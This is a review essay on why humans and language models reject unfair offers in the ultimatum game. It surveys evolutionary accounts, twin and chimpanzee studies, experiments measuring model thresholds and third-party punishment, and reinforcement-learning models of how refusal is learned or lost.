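These replies weaken the explanation but don't refute it. A person can distinguish between strangers and acquaintances and still get angry at both, just as she can know that a film is fiction and still be frightened. But there is also evidence that habits spread in the opposite direction. Dreber and colleagues (2008) let players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma pay extra to hurt their partner. Some did so to their own disadvantage, even though they could punish a partner by no longer cooperating. Akdeniz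 and van Veelen suspect that these players brought a vengefulness that had evolved for one-off encounters into a repeated game.

Another version of the argument is that refusals are left over from the evolution of cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas. Models of that process often rely on Hamilton's rule, under which helping evolves if rb > c, where r measures how closely related the helper and recipient are, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is the cost to the helper. The rule gives someone the same concern for a particular person whether that person is richer or poorer. It can therefore produce altruism or spite, but not inequity aversion, which requires helping a person when ahead of him and harming the same person when behind.

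### Norms that groups teach

Groups may also pass on a standard of fairness by teaching it. According to the theory of cultural group selection, norms spread when they help the groups that hold them outcompete other groups. This could explain why people accept a loss to enforce a norm even when the benefit goes to others.

Refusing unfair offers does not fit this kind of norm well, because it does not increase the sum to be divided. Rand and colleagues point out that a group in which everyone offers and accepts the minimum earns as much on average as one in which everyone splits fairly. An equal split could still be better for the group if money or food does more good to people who have little.

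If the purpose of the norm were efficiency, people should give more to whoever benefits more. Kagel and colleagues (1996) tested this by having players divide chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. An efficient norm would give more chips to the player who valued them more, but the players gave more to the one who valued them less. Akdeniz and van Veelen give the example of a mafia boss who punishes people for paying too little protection money. He refuses offers in much the same way as a responder, but the norm he enforces makes the division less equal and destroys wealth.

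They also object to explanations in which people learn to refuse by copying whoever earns the most. Responders know that refusing costs them money, so a responder who wanted to earn more would not need to copy anyone to see that she should accept.

Culture clearly affects which offers people refuse, since the share they consider insulting differs widely between societies. But this variation doesn't explain why people everywhere seem to find some offers insulting. Natural selection could explain why people are willing to refuse at all, and norms could set how low an offer must be before they do.

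### Twins and apes

Studies of twins can show whether differences in refusal are partly genetic. Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues (2007) had Swedish twins play the ultimatum game and compared identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. The identical twins were more alike, and the researchers estimated from the size of this difference that genes accounted for over 40% of the variation in responders' behaviour and that growing up in the same family accounted for very little.

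This counts against the idea that Swedes differ in their readiness to refuse mainly because their parents taught them different norms. Norms that all Swedes share could still matter, because they would not cause differences between Swedes. The finding also doesn't show whether selection favoured refusing. Genetic variation could persist because refusers and accepters each do well at times, as the commitment account allows, or because selection is too weak to remove mistakes that do little harm. The estimate also depends on assuming that identical twins do not have more similar experiences than fraternal twins.

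Another way to test this is to study other species. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) gave chimpanzees a simplified ultimatum game with raisins. The proposer chose between two trays with fixed splits and pulled the chosen tray partway. The responder could pull it the rest of the way, so that both got their raisins, or leave it, so that neither did. Responders accepted almost any offer that gave them something, even when the proposer had passed up an equal split.

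Proctor and colleagues (2013) reported behaviour that looked more like that of humans. Their chimpanzees chose between a token for an equal division of food and one for a division that favoured the chooser. They chose the equal division more often when the partner had to agree. But the partners never refused an unequal one, so the experiment is evidence about how chimpanzees make offers, not about how they refuse them.

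Patra and colleagues mention studies in which capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and dogs stopped taking part when another animal received a better reward for the same task. This is closer to an impunity game than an ultimatum game, because the animal that stops loses its reward while the other animal keeps its own.

If chimpanzees really do accept whatever they are offered, that counts against several of the explanations. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that chimpanzees, like humans, live in groups of partly related individuals and deal with the same partners repeatedly. If either were enough to produce refusal, chimpanzees should refuse too. They also favour their own group and attack outsiders, so the prejudice in Patra's model isn't unique to humans either.

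On the commitment account, a readiness to refuse is useful only if proposers can foresee it, and humans are exceptionally good at working out what others will do. Humans also depend on plans and agreements that a partner can exploit, so they need commitments more often. But humans also differ from chimpanzees in language and culture, and an explanation based on norms would fit the comparison equally well. The chimpanzees may also not have understood that leaving the tray would deprive the other animal.

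### Could strangers recognise a refuser?

The weakest premise of the commitment account is that strangers could tell refusers from accepters. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest setting this question aside at first. They argue that because people do refuse unfair offers, evolution must have made commitment work somehow. But this argument uses the behaviour that needs explaining as evidence for one explanation of it.

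Some direct evidence suggests that people can recognise those who refuse unfair offers. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) showed people photographs taken before an experiment and asked them to guess who had refused one. The guesses were better than chance. People can also say that they would refuse. In an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), one player could invest 60 kronor, which then became 100, and the other proposed how to divide it. Investors who could threaten to refuse low offers received better ones, although nothing bound them to carry out the threat.

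The first refusers would not have benefited if proposers could guess who would refuse only slightly better than chance. In the example with a sum of 1, a proposer should offer 0.4 only if he thinks the responder is more than 37% likely to be a refuser. Suppose he suspects 55% of refusers from their faces, but also 45% of accepters. If one person in 100 is a refuser, only about 1.2% of the people he suspects are refusers, so he should still offer them 0.05. His guesses should affect his offers only when refusers make up between about 32% and 42% of the population. Above that range, he should offer 0.4 to everyone.

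If one person in 100 is a refuser, his suspicion is worth acting on only if he is at least about 58 times as likely to suspect a refuser as an accepter. A face is unlikely to be that informative, but a reliable account of how someone behaved last time could be. Refusing could therefore have first benefited people among those who knew or heard about each other, and only later affected how strangers treated refusers. That would make the commitment account harder to separate from the repeated-dealings account, since both would rely on people knowing something about each other's past.

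Someone who can pass for a refuser does better than a real one. With q = 1/8, a refuser earns 0.05 on average, while a pretender who gets the same better offers but also accepts the low ones earns about 0.094. As pretenders spread, proposers have less reason to believe anyone who seems likely to refuse. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect a permanent contest between proposers, real refusers and pretenders. Fehr and Fischbacher's responders raised their minimum acceptable offers when proposers could see their record. Akdeniz and van Veelen think these responders were partly pretending, and that pretending is worthwhile only if some people really do refuse.

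Correctly guessing from a photograph who will refuse does not show that refusers benefit. They would benefit only if proposers met or saw responders before making an offer, and if refusers earned more in total than accepters after subtracting what they lost by refusing.

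## Do language models refuse unfair offers?

Large language models are programs trained to predict the text in a huge collection of human writing, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Evolution did not shape them, but they learn from the writing of people who refuse unfair offers and from the many published experiments on such refusals. Researchers test a model as a responder by describing the game to it and asking what it would accept.

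Some language models accept almost any offer, a few demand about half the sum, and most have a minimum between 7% and 22%. Most people in small-stakes experiments demand at least a quarter. But some of the models that accept low offers for themselves are more willing than people are to punish someone who treats a stranger unfairly.

### The lowest share that six models accept

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models for the lowest share of $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 they would accept. This is the strategy method, so no model saw an actual offer. The proposer was either a person or another AI, and the model answered either for itself or as an adviser to a person. The researchers asked each model each question at least 50 times, starting afresh each time, and kept only complete and consistent answers.

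The table gives each model's average minimum, and the minimum at the smallest and largest sums according to the straight line Araujo and Uhlig fitted to its answers.

| Model (developer) | Average minimum | Fitted, $10 | Fitted, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| Distilled DeepSeek R1 32B (DeepSeek) | 16% | 24% | 4% |
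| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 36% | 43% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 47% | 46% | 47% |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one.

GPT-5 mini behaves almost like a responder who cares only about money. Like people, Gemma and the distilled DeepSeek model accept smaller shares when the sum is larger. Mistral requires about half the sum, whatever its size, though its answers vary widely.

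The averages combine situations with very different results. Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed analysis implies that when Llama 3.3 plays for itself against another AI, it asks for about 2% of 10 dollars and about 53% of 10,000 dollars, the reverse of the human pattern. In the other three combinations of players, it asks for about 7% of the smaller sum and almost none of the larger one. Gemma's answer is most human when it advises a person who faces another person, the situation most like a published experiment. There it asks for about 35% of 10 dollars, compared with 11% to 19% in the other combinations.

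After controlling for the sum and the type of proposer, the distilled DeepSeek model and Llama 3.3 set their minimums about 10 points lower when advising a person than when playing for themselves. Llama 3.2 set its minimums about 30 points higher when advising. But the wording of the question also changed, from the lowest share the model "would" accept to the lowest share the person "should" accept. A person might well answer those two questions differently, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to whose money it was.

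All six models offered more on average as proposers than they demanded as responders. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5%, and Llama 3.2 offered 68%. In the revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig attribute such over-generous offers to the risk of refusal, although most of the models they tested would have accepted much less. An experiment in which a model plays against itself will therefore produce few refusals, whatever the smallest offer the model would accept.

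### Answers to actual offers

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, solved this problem by giving responders a fixed schedule of offers. He ran twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a single consumer graphics card. Each model played 20 games as responder at each of nine offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points out of 100.

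He then changed the rules so that a responder who refused an offer received 40 points. A responder who wants as many points as possible should now refuse any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it. A model that only repeats what people did in published experiments would keep the threshold those people used. The altered game is therefore a better test than the ordinary one, where a model might accept a low offer because it calculated that accepting earns more points, because it was repeating a textbook answer or because it tends to agree.

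Only one of the twelve models put its threshold at 40, as the new rules required, and it was the only one trained to reason at length before answering. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Three never showed a threshold. Another had none in the ordinary game but showed one in the altered game, at the level where people put theirs instead of at 40.

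The total number of refusals would not have shown any of this. Six of the nine offers were below 40, so a model that followed the new rules perfectly would have the same refusal rate as one that refused two thirds of offers at random.

These were mostly small models, and Bin Tareaf switched off the reasoning mode in those that had one. He considers only one of his findings robust, which concerns how groups of models settle on shared names, and calls the rest, including the results on refusal, exploratory.

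Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, also used actual offers. They told Llama 3.3 70B that a proposer with 100 tokens had offered it a specific number, from 10 to 100, and asked it to accept or refuse. Some versions of the prompt began with six worked examples of other offers, each with a line of reasoning and a decision. Changing how many of these examples ended in acceptance moved the model's threshold between roughly 10 and 40 tokens.

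The low end of that range matches the 10% average that Araujo and Uhlig found for the same model. The two methods may therefore agree, but six examples changed the model's threshold by more than most of the models in the table above differ from each other.

A model's refusals are weaker evidence of its dispositions if it can bargain again. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), Yadav, Lan and colleagues ran a game in which a refusal led to another offer, for up to five rounds. A model loses nothing by refusing an early offer if a later one is better. The researchers also told each model to be greedy, fair or selfless, and the models almost always chose strategies to match. If a model refuses because it was told to be greedy, its refusal is little evidence of what it would do without that instruction.

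### Do reasoning models refuse less?

Some models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four such models with their non-reasoning counterparts from the same companies. They ran each model 100 times in six games and concluded that reasoning reduces both cooperation and the enforcement of norms.

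Only one of the six games, the ultimatum game, involves refusing an offer. Three of the others measure cooperation. In the remaining two, the model can give up 6 of its own points to take 30 from a player who has behaved badly. In second-party punishment, that player received 50 points from the model and gave nothing back. In third-party punishment, the model has seen that player take points from someone else.

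The table shows the results for three of the companies.

| Model | Average minimum offer, out of 100 | Punished as the injured party | Punished as a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 6.8 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 7.6 | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 21.9 | 79% | 100% |

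The ultimatum results give little support to the claim that reasoning weakens enforcement. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google set slightly lower minimums, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.083 for OpenAI). DeepSeek's reasoning model set a minimum more than twice as high as its non-reasoning counterpart's, a clearly significant difference. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also refused more with its reasoning mode on. Reasoning reduced cooperation and second-party punishment in all four model families, but the families split evenly on whether it reduced refusal.

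Results from other experiments are also mixed. GPT-5 mini reasons before answering and accepts almost anything, while the distilled DeepSeek R1, which also reasons, asked for more than Llama 3.3 and Gemma did. In Bin Tareaf's altered game, where refusing was the profitable choice, the reasoning model was the one that refused. Reasoning may therefore make a model better at working out what pays without consistently changing its willingness to refuse when refusing is costly.

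All of these minimums except R1's are low enough for a proposer to exploit. Gemini 2.0 Flash set an average minimum of 9.2 points with a standard deviation of 3.6. With that average and standard deviation, at most a tenth of its minimums can have been above 20, whatever their distribution. A proposer who offered it 20 points would therefore keep 80 at least nine times in ten and earn at least 72 on average, compared with 50 from an even split.

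### Punishing on a stranger's behalf

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested third-party punishment on a much larger scale in *Outraged AI*. They compared 1,159 adults with thousands of simulated participants, which they created by giving different personas to GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

A participant saw how one player, the dictator, had divided 30 points with another, the receiver. The participant had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the trial, to take away all the points the dictator had kept. The receiver's share stayed the same.

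All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people and about 45 times as high for R1. People punished more as the split became less equal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the split went from 15 and 15 to 16 and 14, and stayed high.

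Punishing a 16-to-14 split looks like applying a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment. It cannot be an attempt to make the players more equal, because it takes the dictator from 2 points ahead to 14 points behind.

The models also gave less weight than people did to the cost of punishing. Liu and colleagues estimated that cost contributed about 31% to people's decisions and between 11% and 28% to the models' decisions. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was more expensive. The two reasoning models took cost into account more than the other two did, which brought them closer to people.

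Liu and colleagues had asked participants to rate their feelings before deciding. In a second experiment, they left out this request for some participants, and both people and models punished less without it. The request increased punishment more in GPT-3.5, V3 and R1 than in people. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that models use something like emotion to make decisions. A more modest reading is that asking a model how bad an unfair split feels draws its attention to the unfairness, and its answer then affects its decision.

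Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, ran a nearly identical game with 54 people and five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They report that the models responded to both the size of the inequality and the cost of punishing. The two teams share two members, and their results are compatible, since a model can respond to cost but less strongly than people do.

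A model that punishes often is not necessarily enforcing fairness. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. After seeing what the others had contributed, models could spend points to fine them, and they tended to fine those who had contributed more. People who do this may be retaliating for earlier fines, but the models that did it most were already doing it in the first round, before anyone had fined them. Allowing punishment slightly lowered contributions.

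### Why refusing and punishing come apart

GPT-4o showed the clearest contrast between the two roles. When punishing cost the same in both, it punished 98% of the time as a bystander but only 13% of the time as the injured party. As a responder, it asked for only 10 points out of 100. DeepSeek-V3 also asked for 10, but it punished on behalf of strangers almost every time.

Part of the explanation may be what the player has left afterwards. A responder starts with nothing and has nothing after refusing, whereas a bystander in Li and Shirado's game starts with 100 points and still has 94 after punishing. The damage done per point given up would favour refusal instead, because refusing an offer of 10 makes the proposer lose 9 points for every point the responder gives up, while the bystander removes only 5.

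Refusing an offer also destroys the whole sum, while punishing the dictator does not reduce the receiver's share. A model trained to be helpful may avoid refusing because it leaves both players with nothing, but may have no such reason to avoid punishing the dictator.

Refusing a poor offer and punishing a dictator for treating a stranger unfairly can also have different motives. Refusal shows that the responder objects to how someone has treated her, whereas punishment for a stranger's sake shows only that the observer objects to unfairness in general. Someone with strong views on how others should share, but little concern for her own share, would accept low offers and still punish for others. Similarly, Croson and Konow's outsiders reacted more strongly to unkindness than the people who had suffered it. A spiteful or envious responder, by contrast, may refuse every low offer and not care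 what happens to strangers.

The questions also encourage different kinds of answer. Asking for a "minimum acceptable offer" resembles a textbook exercise whose answer is any amount above zero, while the punishment prompts describe a wrong and offer a way to act on it. The two versions of Li and Shirado's experiment also describe different wrongs. The injured party's partner fails to give, whereas the bystander sees someone take, which many people consider worse.

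A model's willingness to punish on behalf of others is therefore weak evidence of whether it can protect itself or its user. A proposer dealing with DeepSeek-V3 only needs to know the smallest offer it will accept.

### Changing the model's mood or its internal state

Researchers can also intervene in a model and see whether its refusals change. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, in two ways. They either described an emotional state in the prompt and asked the model to act as if it were in that state, or added a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity while it produced its answer.

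Sadness and disgust both made the model refuse more unfair offers, as they do in people. When prompts induced the emotion, this may only reflect what the model has learned about sad people. In a gambling task, one model's reasoning was that it should avoid the gamble because the user wanted it to show fear, and the model prompted to show fear never gambled. Changing the model's internal state directly had smaller, less reliable effects, but they were more like those in people, and a model cannot produce them just by reading an instruction.

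Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal activity behind generosity in Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model play the dictator game as a generous person and as a selfish one, then compared its activity in the two cases using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into features researchers can often interpret. They used the differences to build a "steering vector", a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's activity in other games.

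Adding the vector made the model give more as dictator, offer more as proposer, and demand a higher minimum offer as responder. Subtracting it lowered all three. The features that Zhang and colleagues found in one game therefore also influence refusal in another, which would be surprising if the model had memorised a separate answer for each game.

A responder who cares more about the proposer should accept smaller offers, so the direction of the effect suggests that the vector represents equal sharing more than kindness. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, treated accepting an offer as the altruistic choice, and labelled accepted offers "high altruism" when they trained one of their steering tools. Both teams set out to make models more altruistic, but they disagreed about whether an altruistic responder accepts or refuses.

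The vector might also simply make the model name a larger share. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it changes numerical answers in general, using three reasoning puzzles, and found almost no effect. But those puzzles have fixed correct answers and are not about dividing money, so the test cannot rule out a general tendency to answer closer to half.

### Do the answers reveal a disposition?

A model with a disposition to refuse unfair offers should have about the same minimum acceptable share when the partner, the sum or the description changes. Most of the models fail this test. Llama 3.2's minimum is 14% of 10 dollars when both players are AIs and more than half when either player is a person. GPT-5 mini comes closest to passing, but its consistent tendency is to accept offers.

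Nobody pays a model, so refusing costs it nothing. Its answers can still be informative, because the imaginary sums influence most models and an agent that negotiates a real purchase also acts by producing text. The more serious problem is that such an agent has instructions from a user, a longer conversation history and perhaps a budget, and none of the experiments on refusal reproduces these conditions. The experiments show how a model responds to a short description of a game, and those responses may not carry over to real negotiations.

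Wording affects models' behavior as much as the rules do. Worked examples moved Llama's threshold, and wording also changes what models offer as proposers. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found that adding a sentence asking them to behave like a human raised most models' offers. Only five of the ten offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The other five either did not treat the possibility of refusal as a reason to offer more or did not connect the two games as a strategic player would.

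The models have almost certainly read about the ultimatum game. Fan and colleagues found that the internal features most active in Llama 3.3 during the game concerned payoffs in social settings, cooperation and competition in game theory, and the language of offers and counteroffers. Araujo and Uhlig concluded from models' written explanations that copying published results plays little or no role. These explanations are weak evidence, because they are also text that a model has learned to produce, and Araujo and Uhlig warn that they do not reliably show how a model reached its answer.

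A model could also have learned to accept or refuse unfair offers from published work. Theorists write that a responder should accept any positive amount, and experimenters write that people refuse offers of 20%. GPT-5 mini could have learned its answer from the first and Gemma from the second. To tell a memorized answer from a disposition, a researcher has to change the game so that the published answers no longer apply, as Bin Tareaf did when he paid responders 40 points for refusing. Most of his models did not adjust fully, which is evidence against payoff calculation, but models that showed no threshold in either game are very unlikely to have been reproducing the human one from memory.

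Experiments with people suggest that stating a threshold is also different from refusing an actual offer. Nobody appears to have tested a range of models on both with the same wording and sums, so the best available evidence on how the two compare is the agreement between the two estimates for Llama 3.3. Such an experiment would be simple to run, and it could include a version with real consequences, such as a budget that the agent must spend on a later task.

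The answers in these experiments are best described as defaults, which depend on the model and shift with the prompt. Defaults can still matter in practice. Most of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment gave fairly consistent answers once the sum and the players were fixed, so a proposer with access to the same model could ask it beforehand what it would accept. The proposer would then know the responder's minimum, and that is when a readiness to refuse benefits the responder. But the proposer would also learn that most of these models accept low offers.

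### How old are the models?

Nearly all the measurements of refusal and punishment come from models that date from 2025 or earlier.

| Experiment | Newest model, with its release date | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Araujo and Uhlig | GPT-5 mini, August 2025 | stated a minimum |
| Bin Tareaf | at least as recent as Qwen3, April 2025 | answered actual offers |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, April 2025 | answered actual offers |
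| Li and Shirado | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | stated a minimum, punished |
| Liu and colleagues | o3-mini, January 2025 | punished for others |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 | answered actual offers |
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | punished for others |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | stated a minimum |

Many of these models were also small for their time. The two that required the largest shares, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, are the smallest of the six in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment whose size is public. Their minimum of half may reflect a poor grasp of the game more than a firm standard of fairness.

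Researchers do not appear to have published tests of the leading models of late 2026 as responders. Polachek and colleagues tested slightly newer models than GPT-5 mini, but only as proposers. Later models may accept almost anything, as GPT-5 mini does, or reject offers below about a fifth of the total, as DeepSeek-R1 did. Existing results give no firm basis for predicting which.

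## Does training preserve or remove the disposition to refuse?

Language models differ widely in the lowest offer they accept, most likely because developers train them differently. Developers first train a model to predict human text, then tune it on people's judgements of its answers until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score.

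Nobody appears to have run the ultimatum game on the same model before and after each stage of training. The table separates what researchers have shown from what is still conjecture.

| Stage | Shown | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human text | Models can reproduce human refusals | Models also refuse when they bargain for themselves |
| Tuning for helpfulness | Tuned models differ greatly from each other | Tuning makes models too accommodating |
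| Reinforcement learning | Small programs stop refusing when it brings them nothing, and can keep refusing when it raises later offers | Language models would do the same |

### Imitating people who refuse

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes an early attempt to use a model in place of human responders. In its scenario, one named person offers another from $0 to $10 of a $10 total, and the model chooses whether the second person accepts. The researchers used 10,000 pairs of names to imitate a varied group of participants.

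When a model refuses an offer in such a scene, it is predicting what a character would do. A model could correctly predict that a stranger would turn down $1 and still accept $1 when it bargains for a user. Tak and colleagues similarly caution that their models may have learned how sadness and disgust affect refusals from descriptions of the experiments, because the game is so widely studied.

Researchers can nevertheless train a program to act on predicted refusals. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), they used a language model's answers about how a person would respond to train a separate responder program, which refused offers below 20% of a 10-dollar sum. A proposer that learned by trial and error then settled on keeping 8 dollars and offering 2, the least the responder would take. When the researchers used answers that insisted on a fair split, the same kind of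 proposer ended up near 5 and 5. Imitation can therefore produce effective refusals, but they secure only the minimum share that the responder has learned to demand.

### Tuning for helpfulness

Developers often tune models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Several models offered far more than half of the sum, which leads Araujo and Uhlig to suspect that RLHF makes models too polite to bargain well.

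Their data cannot confirm this, since they tested no untuned models. The responder results also fit this explanation badly. Llama 3.2 and Mistral gave away the most as proposers (68% and 62%) but also demanded the most as responders. A model that had learned to give way should have been lenient in both roles. These two may just tend to name large shares.

*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) compares several generations of models. GPT-3.5 refused more often than people on average, except when the offer was zero, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused less often. Several other models came closer to people but switched more abruptly from refusing to accepting as offers rose. The researchers suggest that the older GPT-3 may have stuck too closely to its training data because it lacked the extensive RLHF of its successors. But the generations also differ in size and training text, so these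 comparisons cannot isolate the effect of tuning.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model. R1 had much more reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and as a responder in Li and Shirado's experiment, it asked for more than twice as much as V3. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always weaken refusal, although R1's training rewarded correct answers to problems, not money from bargains.

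### Learning from reward when offers stay the same

Suppose training rewards a program for the money it earns from bargains, and the program repeatedly receives an offer of x, which it accepts with probability p. Refusing earns nothing, so the program earns px per offer on average, which increases as it accepts more often.

A common design stores the program's tendency to accept as a number θ, the log-odds, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). Each learning step changes θ in the direction that increases average earnings, by

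α · x · p(1 − p),

where α is the learning rate. The program learns only from the offers it accepts, because a refusal earns zero and gives it nothing to reinforce. This explains the factor p. The factor 1 − p is there because a program that already accepts nearly every time has little left to change. The probability p itself rises at this rate multiplied by p(1 − p) once more.

The formula implies that a program unlearns refusal, but slowly when offers are small or refusal is firm. The table gives the approximate number of steps this takes when α = 0.1 and the amount to be split is 10 euros.

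| Offer | Steps to go from accepting 1% to 10% | Steps to go from accepting 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 euro | 949 | 266 |
| 2 euros | 474 | 133 |
| 4 euros | 237 | 66 |

Training takes longer to break a firm habit of refusing offers than to do all the learning that follows. A program that never accepted an offer would never learn to accept one. Evolutionary models that explain refusal by noise rely on the same effect.

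A developer can change the result by rewarding refusals. If refusing earns a reward r, the step becomes α(x − r)p(1 − p), and the program learns to refuse any offer smaller than r. A user may find it hard to say how large r should be, or exactly what share they want. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) gives the example of someone who would be happy with 32.4%. In its experiment, the user instead supplies ten example games, a language model uses them to judge which outcomes the user would want, and those judgements serve as the reward for training a responder.

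In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), simulated players learn from both their earnings and a fairness goal. As the reward for fairness increases, the responders' strategy shifts first in one direction and then in the other.

The calculation assumes a proposer that never changes, which is realistic for some training. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a language model to propose splits to a responder that does not learn. If a developer reversed the roles and trained the responder against a fixed proposer, no refusal could improve a later offer, so the training should remove refusals that earn nothing.

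### When the proposer learns too

*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple ultimatum game in which the proposer either splits 10 dollars equally or keeps 8 and offers 2. The responder always accepts the equal split and accepts the 2 dollars with probability a. If f is the probability of an equal split, the responder earns 5f + 2(1 − f)a on average and the proposer earns 5f + 8(1 − f)a.

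If both players learn by the rule above and each treats the other as fixed, the responder's log-odds of accepting rise in proportion to 2(1 − f)a(1 − a). The proposer's log-odds of offering an equal split change in proportion to f(1 − f)(5 − 8a), so the proposer becomes fairer while a is below 5/8 and greedier when a is above it. That threshold, 62.5%, is the usual break-even acceptance rate for an 80:20 offer.

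The result depends on how often the responder refuses unfair offers at the start. If the proposer begins by offering equal splits half the time and the responder begins by accepting 2 dollars half the time, equal splits rise only to about 57% before the responder's acceptance rate passes 5/8, and the proposer then shifts permanently to offering 2 dollars. If the responder begins by accepting 2 dollars 27% of the time, as people did in one 10-dollar experiment, equal splits reach about 98% before the same shift happens. If it begins at 10%, the proposer keeps offering equal splits for more than a hundred million steps. In every case, occasional unfair offers train the responder to accept more often, but a responder that rarely accepts at the start changes too slowly for this to matter in practice.

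What a model learns from human text and tuning could therefore determine how reinforcement learning later changes it. Most of the language models tested as responders set their minimum acceptable offer at 22% or less, so many would start out accepting 20%, and a proposer that learned from their responses would learn to make low offers.

A responder can do better if its training accounts for how its refusals change what the proposer learns. Willi and colleagues compared several methods that do this, each of which assumes the other player will take a learning step of a set size, called the look-ahead rate. At low look-ahead rates, every method ended with the unfair split, but at a high rate, their own method, COLA, was the only one that consistently reached the equal split. Older methods assume that the other player does not look ahead, while COLA has each player expect the other to look ahead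 too. These methods all require access to the other player's internal settings, which a bargaining agent would rarely have.

### Patient and impatient learners

Responders can also discover the value of refusing without seeing inside the proposer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, simulated two players who alternate as proposer and responder and learn by trial and error. Offers and minimums could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum. Each player kept a table of how much every choice was worth in every situation, and updated the value Q of its latest choice by the rule

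new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + α · (earnings + γ · best Q available next).

A small α means the player keeps more of its past experience. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to future earnings. The situation consisted of the previous round's offer and minimum, so proposers could see a responder's minimum even when the last offer had exceeded it.

| α | γ | Where play ends up |
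|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | mostly equal splits, otherwise low offers that responders accept |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | low offers that responders accept |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | unstable, with several patterns surviving |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | responders accept anything and proposers choose almost at random |

A patient responder who is getting 0.3 sometimes tries demanding at least 0.5. If the proposer gives in, both settle on equal splits. Otherwise, the deal fails and the responder goes back to accepting 0.3. Impatient responders have no reason to try. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) likewise concludes that a higher minimum may cost responders money at first but earns them more in the long run.

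Suppose one refusal is enough to raise every later offer from l to 0.5. Refusing costs the responder l now and gains 0.5 − l in each later round. Those gains are worth (0.5 − l)γ / (1 − γ) today, where the discount factor γ measures the responder's patience. Refusing therefore pays if γ is above 2l, which is 0.2 for an offer of 0.1 and 0.9 for an offer of 0.45.

The simulations fit this rule surprisingly well, given that real refusals do not always succeed. With γ at 0.9, nearly all offers are equal splits when the low offer is 0.1, around 80% are when it is 0.25, and equal splits are about as common as low offers when it is 0.45. With a low offer of 0.3, the two are about equally common when γ is 0.6, which is the rule's break-even point.

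Zheng and colleagues conclude that people's wish to maximise their long-run earnings is enough to explain fairness. That goes too far, because their simulated players meet the same partners for a hundred million rounds, while people reject unfair offers from strangers in games they play once. The simulation is better evidence about AI agents that deal repeatedly with the same counterparts. It also allows no offers between 0.3 and 0.5, so a proposer cannot find out whether 0.4 would be accepted.

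### The case for keeping refusal

Anyone who commits first can exploit a responder that accepts every offer, and a proposer who can test a copy of an AI responder beforehand will know that it will accept anything.

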